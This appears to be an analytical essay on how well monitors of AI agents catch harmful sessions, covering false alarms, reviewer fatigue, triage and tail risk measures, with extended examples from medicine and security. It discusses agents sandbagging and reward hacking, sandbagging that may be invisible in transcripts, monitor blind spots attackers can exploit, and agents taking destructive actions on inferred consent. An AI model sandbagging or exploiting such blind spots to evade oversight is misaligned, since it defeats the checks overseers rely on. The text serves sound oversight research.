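Results on MALT may overstate how well monitors work. METR found only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. It produced the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sandbag, then removing mentions of the instruction from the model's reasoning. These prompted examples are often obvious, and METR warned that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a transcript, since a model holding back may look just like a weaker model. METR did not consider a strong result on MALT sufficient evidence that a monitor can detect real risks.

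A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using some of the original monitors and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed METR's prompt as little as possible. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. A year of progress in AI had clearly improved detection of reward hacking but hardly changed detection of sandbagging, which fits METR's suspicion that some sandbagging leaves too little trace in the transcript. Hall and Thompson could not test Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5 because both refused to review the logs.

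Hall and Thompson concluded that the monitors they tested were not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, because each step closer to full detection brought more false alarms. They thought the same monitors could be extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. For that purpose, individual mistakes matter less, as long as the two error rates are known. If a monitor flags a share q of all sessions, the base rate is

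π = (q − f) / (d − f).

If a monitor flags 80% of the sessions it should flag and 5% of the sessions it shouldn't, and it flags 8% of all sessions, the base rate can be estimated as (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%. This estimate works even though more than half of the monitor's alarms are false.

The monitor can estimate how often misbehaviour occurs only when it is fairly common. At the company's base rate, if the monitor's true false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate would be more than 100 times too high. So for rare and serious harm, such a monitor would be unreliable both for catching every case and for counting the cases.

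The 5% rate suits METR's work better than the company's. In an evaluation with 1,000 harmless transcripts, it means 50 false alarms, which a few researchers can check. The company would get 50,000 false alarms a day.

### Comparing a monitor with the model it watches

A language model that refuses harmful requests acts as a kind of monitor. Its detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it refuses, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used these refusals as a baseline for monitors that read a model's activations. For each of 15 models, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. This prevented a monitor from beating the baseline just by flagging more prompts overall.

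The test prompts were existing requests, misleadingly reworded. The 1,712 harmful ones included requests with a persuasive justification or a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safety training. The 536 harmless ones included innocent requests with violent-sounding words. Without a monitor, the typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a published monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the model refused on its own. When Mishra and colleagues moved the monitor's reading point from the end of the user's request to just before the model's reply, it caught 44%.

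The median detection rate across the 15 models rose from 32% to 44%, but the median gain over refusal within a single model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. The monitor did clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

Much of this gain may not make the model safer. The activations just before the reply largely reflect whether the model will refuse, so the monitor tends to miss the harmful prompts that the model is least likely to refuse. Mishra and colleagues also identified refusals by looking for standard phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. When they checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the monitor's extra detections were therefore prompts that the model had already handled safely.

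The same results include a real case in which the monitor with the higher AUROC caught less. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, had a median AUROC of 0.811 on these prompts and caught 39.5% at the matched false-alarm rate. The version of Latent Guard that reads just before the reply had a lower AUROC, 0.779, but caught 43.9%. A classifier that used only the text of the prompt had the same AUROC as Llama Guard 3 but caught 34.9%.

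### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on a test set may give 7% in use because the test set was a small sample. One of Gao's thresholds passed the 80% detection requirement at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, but its actual rate was 11.4%, over the limit. Statistical methods can correct for this sampling error with a slightly more cautious threshold, which raises fewer false alarms.

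*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. At each step, a second model gives the output so far a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold λ. To set λ, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled outputs that resemble the ones the monitor will check in use. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that trigger an alarm at any step, which avoids confusing per-check and per-session rates.

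The simpler method is conformal risk control. If n is the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set, R(λ) the share of them that threshold λ would flag, and ε the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the operator picks the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

In effect, the formula adds one imaginary false alarm to the count. With 999 harmless outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. This guarantees that the false-alarm rate will be within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the rate for a particular set could still exceed it.

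The stricter method protects against that bad luck. For each threshold λ, it calculates an upper confidence bound U(λ) on the true false-alarm rate, and it picks the largest λ for which U(λ) ≤ ε. The true rate is then within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This makes the threshold more cautious, so the monitor would catch less. With the same 999 outputs and an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence, the threshold could flag only four of them instead of nine. On 762 new requests, one of Gao's thresholds, certified for a 5% limit, had an actual false-alarm rate of only 2.1% and caught 71% of the harmful requests.

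Both guarantees assume that future outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Results from Mishra and colleagues show how far false alarms can rise when they don't. They set the threshold of one activation monitor using only harmless prompts with alarming words, on which the monitor did very well. At that threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wording, while the models themselves refused 4%. An operator who calibrated on the first kind of prompt and then received the second would have far exceeded the false-alarm limit, despite the guarantee.

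The guarantee also covers only false alarms and sets no minimum detection rate. Schirmer and colleagues kept the false-alarm rate within its limits on two sets of harmful outputs, but detection rates differed. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on data of the same kind, the monitor caught close to 100% of harmful outputs. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful answers, the monitor relied on the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard and never reached 80%. They also tested detection of wrong answers to maths problems. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong answers when it used a specialised scoring model and about 50% when it used the answering model's own confidence.

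An operator who cares more about misses can instead use the method to limit the miss rate, without controlling the false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues also describe this version. It requires a calibration set of harmful cases that resemble future ones, which is harder to get than a set of harmless ones, especially when attackers keep changing their methods. Because the guarantee applies to the average miss rate, a monitor could meet a 5% limit while missing every case of one rare kind.

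## What many false alarms do to the people who review them

A harmful case counts as detected once the monitor flags it, but a flag often prevents no harm until someone reads it and acts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company in the running example would need people to read about 10,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false because harm is rare.

Hospitals call the general problem alarm fatigue. The term covers four effects with different causes:

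| Effect | Cause | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | There are more alarms than time to read them | Leaves alarms unread or hurries through them |
| Distrust (the cry-wolf effect) | Many earlier alarms were false | Responds late or not at all, even with time to respond |
| Prevalence effect | Real cases are rare among those reviewed | Looks at a real case and fails to recognise it |
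| Complacency | The system is usually right | Stops checking it carefully |

A reviewer with a long queue of mostly false alarms may suffer from several of these effects at once, and most field studies cannot separate them.

### Overload

In the intensive care study by Drew and colleagues, bedside monitors produced 2.56 million alarms in 31 days, across 461 patients and 77 beds. Many were silent text messages, but the audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms that nurse scientists checked, 88.8% were false.

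Even true alarms often needed no response. The monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Precision can therefore overstate how useful a monitor's alarms are.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not count the patients whom nurses overlooked because of them. As an example of the possible consequences, they cite a widely reported death at a prestigious hospital. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

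Intensive care nurses also spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue and do not agree on how to measure fatigue. The evidence that hospitals have too many alarms is much better than the evidence on how much harm this does.

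A monitor can raise many alarms and still miss most cases, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. Wong and colleagues tested the first version in 2021 on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alarms for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The researchers and Epic, the developer, disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

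The second version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to flag 60% of patients with sepsis, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Many of these alarms are repeats, because the model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Counting each visit once, between one in eight and one in four flagged patients had sepsis.

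Computer security teams face even more alerts. *True attacks, attack attempts, or benign triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million network alerts collected over four years from one security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. That is about 79,000 a day, far more than people could investigate one by one.

### Distrust after false alarms

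People can ignore an alarm even when they have time to respond. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a simulator experiment in which student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alarm warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the alarm gave more false warnings, the pilots complied with it less. Their performance on the flying task improved, so ignoring a poor alarm had a benefit.

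Security analysts describe a similar loss of trust. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. One analyst estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false, but said the team still had to look at them.

Most of these alarms were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects a suspicious pattern that has a legitimate cause. One customer apparently sold fold-down "drop tables", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. The analysts could not turn the alarm off, because a real attack would set off the same alarm.

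Analysts also distrusted tools that gave no reason for an alarm, and they respected alarms more when these came from rules they had written for their own network. Better explanations might therefore reduce distrust even if the share of false alarms stayed the same.

Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust may have played a part in the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool flagged the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off.

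The interviews recorded what analysts think of their alarms but did not measure how many real attacks the analysts miss. Analysts' opinions also differ. In an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

The strongest evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts, from five facilities, that aircraft might come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond to them late more often, and aircraft did not come too close more often at those facilities.

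Controllers often responded before the alert sounded because they were already watching the traffic, unlike a reviewer who first learns of a problem from the alarm. About half the alerts were true, a far higher share than in intensive care or in the running example.

In other air traffic systems, a much larger share of alarms is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system were false. Wickens and colleagues showed that reviewers do not necessarily distrust alarms when half are false and they have another source of information. That result is weak evidence about what happens when nearly every alarm is false.

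### Missing rare cases because they are rare

Reviewers can also open an alarm, look at the evidence and fail to see the harm. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task, and varied how often a target was present. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives their results:

| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
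|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Fleck and Mitroff later suggested that the volunteers sometimes pressed the "no target" key too quickly out of habit. If that were the whole explanation, professionals who write a report on each case might not have the problem.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on breast-screening specialists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

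The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

False alarms moved in the opposite direction, rising from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. This pattern suggests that when cancer is rare, radiologists require more evidence before reporting it, even though they may be just as able to distinguish it from healthy tissue.

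The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argued that motivation was unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder with what they believe are real patients. An experiment that varied only the share of cancers was impractical, because radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would take too long.

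The rarest targets may be the hardest to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI agents might therefore catch common misbehaviour but miss rare kinds, even if many alarms are real.

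Among the alarms a reviewer sees, the share that are real is the monitor's precision. In the running example it is about 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest rate Wolfe and colleagues tested. A monitor with fewer false alarms should therefore make its reviewers more accurate as well as less busy. But their experiments used images, and the effect could be larger or smaller for people who read records of an AI agent's actions.

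The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was showing bursts of images with many targets and then telling the searchers whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

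### Complacency when the system is usually right

A distrustful reviewer stops believing the alarms, while a complacent one stops looking for mistakes because the system rarely makes any. AI agents can easily make reviewers complacent, because most of what the agents ask permission to do is harmless.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The testers' decline could come from complacency, tiredness or the rarity of dangerous commands, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

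Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to object to broader proposals.

People did better in an experiment with fewer requests, a much larger share of which were harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants either had to approve each action, relied on automatic review by a model, or set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

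The reported results imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for automatic review and 40% for standing rules. So people did at least as well as the model in this study, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. One possible reason is that 39% of the actions were harmful, and nobody had time to get used to dozens of safe ones. The tasks, participants and models also differed between the two.

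Standing rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person but did not make people more careful. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, participants had personally approved 133. Reducing requests is therefore not enough if people cannot tell which ones to refuse.

Reviewers may not notice that they are doing badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. An operator therefore cannot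 judge its reviewers by how active or confident they are.

### Detection by the whole system

If an alarm does nothing until a person confirms it, the detection rate of the whole system is

D = d × o × j,

where d is the monitor's detection rate, o is the chance that a reviewer opens a real alarm, and j is the chance that the reviewer then judges it correctly.

Compare a monitor whose alarms all get reviewed with a more sensitive one that raises too many:

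| | Fewer alarms | More alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| Share of alarms opened | 100% | 10% |
| Reviewer's accuracy on real alarms | 95% | 95% |
| Detection by the whole system | 76% | 9% |

The more sensitive monitor is better only if reviewers open at least 84% of its alarms.

The 95% accuracy is an assumption and may be too high. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre assessed real alarms from their own workplace. According to the abstract, 83% of their decisions were correct, but they could rarely justify them correctly. The 83% covers both true and false alarms, so accuracy on true ones could be higher or lower.

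The company's reviewers can read about 100 of the 10,000 alarms a day. If they chose at random, the system would catch 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.9%, of harmful sessions. A sensible operator would open the highest-scoring alarms first, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. The share of harmful sessions caught would then be the monitor's detection rate at a 0.01% false alarm rate, multiplied by the reviewers' accuracy. This works less well if many alarms share the same score, as they could with the monitors METR tested.

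The three factors also affect one another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and argues that a monitor that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Its results come from modelling, not from a study of human reviewers, but the prevalence effect is a separate reason to expect the same.

Suppose reviewers opened every alarm and were as accurate as the radiologists, catching 88% of real cases when half the alarms are real and 70% when only 1% are. If a monitor flagged 80% of real cases and half its alarms were real, the monitor and reviewers together would catch 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, of real cases. If it flagged 95% but only 1% of its alarms were real, they would catch 0.95 × 0.70, or 67%. Reviewers of AI agents won't have the same error rates as radiologists, but a more sensitive monitor could still cause the whole system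 to catch fewer real cases, even with unlimited staff.

The formula also gives only an average. Reviewers may do worst on the same subtle cases that are hard for the monitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind on attacks that could tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. During such an attack, the system would catch less than it did in an ordinary test.

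Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests a session. For these users o is zero, however well they would have judged the requests.

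The formula does not apply if the monitor can stop an action by itself, as Claude Code's classifier can. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier and the testers both blocked 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The results would be very different under different rules:

| Rule for stopping a command | Commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The person blocks it | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier blocks it | 937 (89%) |
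| Either one blocks it | 943 (90%) |
| Both must block it | 137 (13%) |

Requiring a person to confirm each alarm would have thrown away most of the classifier's detections. But the testers didn't know which commands the classifier had flagged, and people who saw only flagged commands would probably check them more carefully.

### Whether automatic triage solves the problem

Another model can sort the alarms before people see them, as OpenAI does. Simple filters can help too. Wong and colleagues estimated that silencing repeat sepsis alarms for eight hours would greatly reduce their number but leave precision low. A model that judges each alarm can also improve precision.

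Triage adds a fourth factor to the formula:

D = d × t × o × j,

where t is the share of real alarms that the triage model passes on. With the second check described earlier, t is 95% and the company has about 109 alarms a day left to review. If reviewers open all of them and judge 95% of the real ones correctly, the whole system catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86% of harmful sessions. Without triage, random selection caught 0.9%.

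Triage can therefore solve most of the overload problem if the two models make different mistakes. It should also reduce the prevalence effect, because a much larger share of the remaining alarms is real. A model's performance also does not decline over long sessions, as the classifier's steady results showed.

But some of the misses now happen in the triage step, where nobody sees them. The company's second check would discard about 9,900 false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days, so only about one discarded alarm in 21,000 would be real. Someone who checked 100 discarded alarms at random every day would find a real one about once every seven months, and the company could therefore run a much worse triage model for a long time without noticing.

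The second stage of Claude Code's classifier also reduced false alarms but increased misses, which may be concentrated in certain kinds of cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A triage model with such a weakness could repeatedly dismiss one kind of harmful case while its average detection rate stayed high.

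Triage could also make reviewers complacent. If the model usually sorts alarms correctly and gives a reason for each decision, reviewers may accept its reasons without checking the underlying record.

The company could measure all of these losses together by planting known harmful sessions. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely check radiologists by secretly inserting mammograms, as their study had done. The company could insert harmful sessions upstream of the monitor, count how many a reviewer correctly identifies at the end, and check whether the monitor, the triage model or the reviewer missed each of the others. The result would apply only to the kinds of harm that the company had thought to plant.

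## Worst case, worst group, quantile and expected shortfall

If the company plants many harmful sessions of each of 100 kinds, it can calculate a miss rate for each kind as well as an overall one. Suppose it tests two monitors this way, and the 100 kinds are equally common in real use. Monitor A misses 2% of the sessions of each kind, while Monitor B misses every session of one kind and no sessions of the other 99 kinds.

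| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 2% | 1% | B |
| Miss rate on the worst kind | 2% | 100% | A |
| 95% quantile of the miss probability | 2% | 0% | B |
| Average over the worst tenth (expected shortfall) | 2% | 10% | A |
| Chance of at least one miss in 100 random harmful cases | 87% | 63% | B |

Monitor B lets through half as much harm as monitor A, but anyone who finds B's blind spot can get past it every time. Before deciding which of these facts should determine acceptance, we need to define the measures exactly, because each one fails in a different way.

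All four measures are based on m(x), the probability that the monitor misses harmful case x. If X is a random harmful case, the average miss rate is M = E[m(X)].

### The worst single case

The strictest measure is the largest miss probability on any case at all:

worst case = maxₓ m(x).

In theory, the worst-case miss rate is 2% for A and 100% for B, but in practice it is 100% for almost any monitor. A model usually gives the same session the same score, or nearly the same, each time it reads it, so it either always misses that session or always catches it. A real version of A would probably miss 2% of the sessions of each kind and miss those same sessions again on a second try, so its worst case would also be 100%.

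The CT reader in the first section rated three diseased patients "definitely normal", and one of METR's monitors scored an agent that had changed the clock 0. A rule that required a good worst case would reject both, along with every other monitor that doesn't flag everything. The measured worst case also depends on how hard people have searched for it. Searching still helps by showing developers what to fix, but the result can't be used to rank two monitors that both fail.

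### The worst group

A less extreme measure averages within groups of cases and takes the worst group:

worst-group miss rate = max over groups g of E[m(X) | X in g].

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used three tasks to show how far a model's worst-group performance can be from its average. In the first, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. The second task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. In the third, a model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and words like "never" were a misleading clue.

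Sagawa and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. This worked well only when they also stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly.

| Task | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Worst group | Worst-group training: average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
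| Contradiction | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group improved by 12 to 46 percentage points, while the average fell by about one point. So the tradeoff between average and tail performance may be less severe than in the choice between A and B, at least when developers know the groups in advance.

The worst-group rate is also the highest overall miss rate that a change in the mix of groups could produce, because an average over any mix cannot be higher than the rate in the worst group. If attackers switch to a different kind of harm, A still misses 2%, but B's miss rate could rise from 1% to 100%.

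That protection covers only the groups that have been defined, and the result depends heavily on how they are defined. If the company merges its 100 kinds into ten groups of ten, B's worst-group rate falls to 10%. With two groups of 50, it is 2%, the same as A's. If the company groups sessions by customer, and every customer has the same mix of harm, B's rate is 1% in every group and the results no longer show the blind spot. Dividing the cases ever more finely has the opposite problem, because eventually each group contains one case and the worst group is just the worst single case.

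Small groups also make good monitors look bad. Suppose A's true miss rate is 2% for every kind of session, and the company tests it on 50 sessions of each of the 100 kinds. A should miss one session per kind on average, but there is an 83% chance that it will miss four or more in at least one kind, a measured miss rate of 8% or higher.

### A high quantile

The β quantile of the miss probability is

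q_β = the smallest t for which Pr(m(X) ≤ t) ≥ β.

A 95% quantile of 2% means that for at least 95% of harmful cases, the chance of a miss is 2% or less. A single outlier hardly affects the quantile, which is its advantage over the worst case.

But a quantile doesn't show how bad the results beyond it are. If a monitor C always misses five kinds and never misses the other 95, its 95% quantile is a perfect 0%, while its 96% quantile is 100%. Its average miss rate is 5%, its worst-group miss rate is 100% and its average over the worst tenth is 50%, all worse than A's.

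Finance has had this problem with value at risk, a quantile of a bank's losses. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Value at risk can violate one of them, subadditivity, which requires the combined risk of two holdings to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

The same thing can happen with monitors. Suppose the company runs agents in two departments, and in each one, independently of the other, the monitor misses a session that costs $1 million on 4% of days. The 95% quantile of the daily loss is zero in each department. But at least one department has a loss on 7.8% of days, so the quantile for the whole company is $1 million. A company could therefore pass a test that limits this quantile by splitting its deployment in two and testing each half separately.

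### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall averages over the whole tail instead of reading off the point where it begins. For the worst fraction α of cases,

ES_α = (1/α) ∫ q_u du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

With α = 10%, expected shortfall is the average miss probability over the worst tenth of harmful cases. In the two-department example, the expected shortfall of the daily loss at α = 5% is $0.8 million for each department and about $1.03 million for both together, which is less than the $1.6 million sum. Acerbi and Tasche proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2001) that expected shortfall always satisfies the four properties, and bank regulators have since moved towards it.

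The average over the worst tenth of cases depends on how ties at the quantile are handled. B's 90% quantile is 0%. Averaging over the cases at or above that level includes every case and gives 1%, while averaging over those strictly above it includes only the blind spot and gives 100%. The definition that Acerbi and Tasche recommend takes exactly a tenth of the cases, here the blind spot and nine of the kinds that B always catches, and gives 10%.

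Another formula gives the same number without sorting the cases:

ES_α = min over t of { t + E[max(m(X) − t, 0)] / α }.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) used this approach in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to calculate the quantile and minimise expected shortfall in one procedure. With α = 10%, the best t for B is 0, and the formula gives 0.01/0.1, or 10%. For A, the best t is 0.02, which gives 2%.

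The result depends on α, but it doesn't jump as a quantile does:

| Worst fraction of cases | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 2% | 1% |

Monitor A is better for any tail smaller than half of all cases, so the choice between the two isn't sensitive to the exact value of α.

Expected shortfall has weaknesses too. A very rare blind spot barely affects it. If the kind of case B misses made up only one in 10,000 harmful cases, B's average miss rate over its worst tenth of cases would be 0.1%, far better than A's 2%, although B would still miss that kind every time.

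Expected shortfall also needs a miss rate for each kind of case. Suppose a tester runs each session once and records a 1 for a miss and a 0 for a catch. If misses make up less than a tenth of the results, the worst tenth contains all of them, and its average is M/α. This is 20% for A and 10% for B, which puts B ahead again. Calculated this way, expected shortfall contains no more information than the average. To reveal a blind spot, the tester has to group similar cases together, which again raises the question of who draws the groups.

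### The chance of at least one miss

For some harms, a single miss is a catastrophe, and the operator wants to know whether the monitor will get through a whole year without one. If n harmful cases are independent random draws, the monitor catches all of them with probability (1 − M)ⁿ, so

Pr(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ.

This depends only on the average. It may look like a tail measure, but it always ranks two monitors in the same order as their average miss rates. The ranking can change only if the cases are not independent draws:

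| 100 harmful cases | Chance that A misses at least one | Chance that B misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of kinds | 87% | 63% |
| One of each kind | 87% | 100% |
| All of one kind, chosen at random | 87% | 1% |
| All of the kind that B misses | 87% | 100% |

The third row is misleading if read alone. B is very unlikely to miss anything, but if it does, it misses all 100.

Doing well on this measure is hard for any monitor that checks many harmful sessions. The company's monitor checks 10 harmful sessions a day and has a 5% miss rate, so it has a 40% chance of missing at least one on any day and is practically certain to miss one within a year. To have a 90% chance of a year without a miss, it would need a miss rate of about one in 35,000.

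### Difficulty, severity and time

So far "worst" has meant hardest to detect. It can also mean most damaging or most concentrated in time, and a monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another.

To account for severity, let c(x) be the cost of missing case x, so that the average loss per harmful case is E[c(X)m(X)]. Suppose each missed case costs $10,000 for 99 of the kinds. If a missed case of the remaining kind, the one B misses, costs $10 million, the average loss is about $2,200 with A and $100,000 with B. If it costs only $100, the average losses are about $200 and $1. B's miss rates don't change, so a tail measure based only on miss rates has the same value whether B's blind spot is disastrous or harmless. An operator can avoid this by applying the quantile or expected shortfall to losses, as banks do, but then somebody has to put a cost on each kind of harm.

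Time matters if harmful cases come in bursts. Suppose the company's 10 harmful sessions on any one day are all of the same kind, because one attacker has found a trick and repeats it, and the kind changes at random from day to day:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average misses a day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average misses on the worst 1% of days | 2.1 | 10 |

B misses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and everything on the remaining day. This may be worse than the same number of misses spread over time if ten harmful sessions together can do something that one cannot, or if staff can recover from only a few incidents at a time. Failures can also cluster in time for mechanical reasons, as with the shutdown systems whose hidden faults build up until the next proof test.

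### Stacking two monitors

An operator who finds one monitor's miss rate too high may add a second and raise an alarm if either flags a case. A harmful case then gets through only if both monitors miss it. Two monitors of type B would still miss 1% of harmful cases, because both have the same blind spot. Multiplying their miss rates would give 0.01%, but that calculation is correct only if their errors are independent.

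Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule for computer programs that different people write to the same specification. The derivation is short. Let m(x) be the chance that a program chosen at random from all those people might write fails on input x. Choose two programs separately, and the chance that both fail on that input is m(x)². Averaging over inputs gives E[m²]. The variance of m is E[m²] − (E[m])², so

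Pr(both fail) = (E[m])² + Var(m).

The first term is the probability of failure we would expect if failures were independent. The second measures how much the chance of failure varies between inputs, and it can only raise that probability.

| | Two monitors of type A | Two monitors of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate of each | 2% | 1% |
| Squared mean | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Variance | 0% | 0.99% |
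| Chance that both miss | 0.04% | 1% |

A stack of the monitor with the worse average therefore misses 1/25 as often as a stack of the other. The figure for A assumes that the monitors in the stack miss independently of each other within each kind. Two copies of the same model would probably miss the same 2% of sessions, so the second would add almost nothing.

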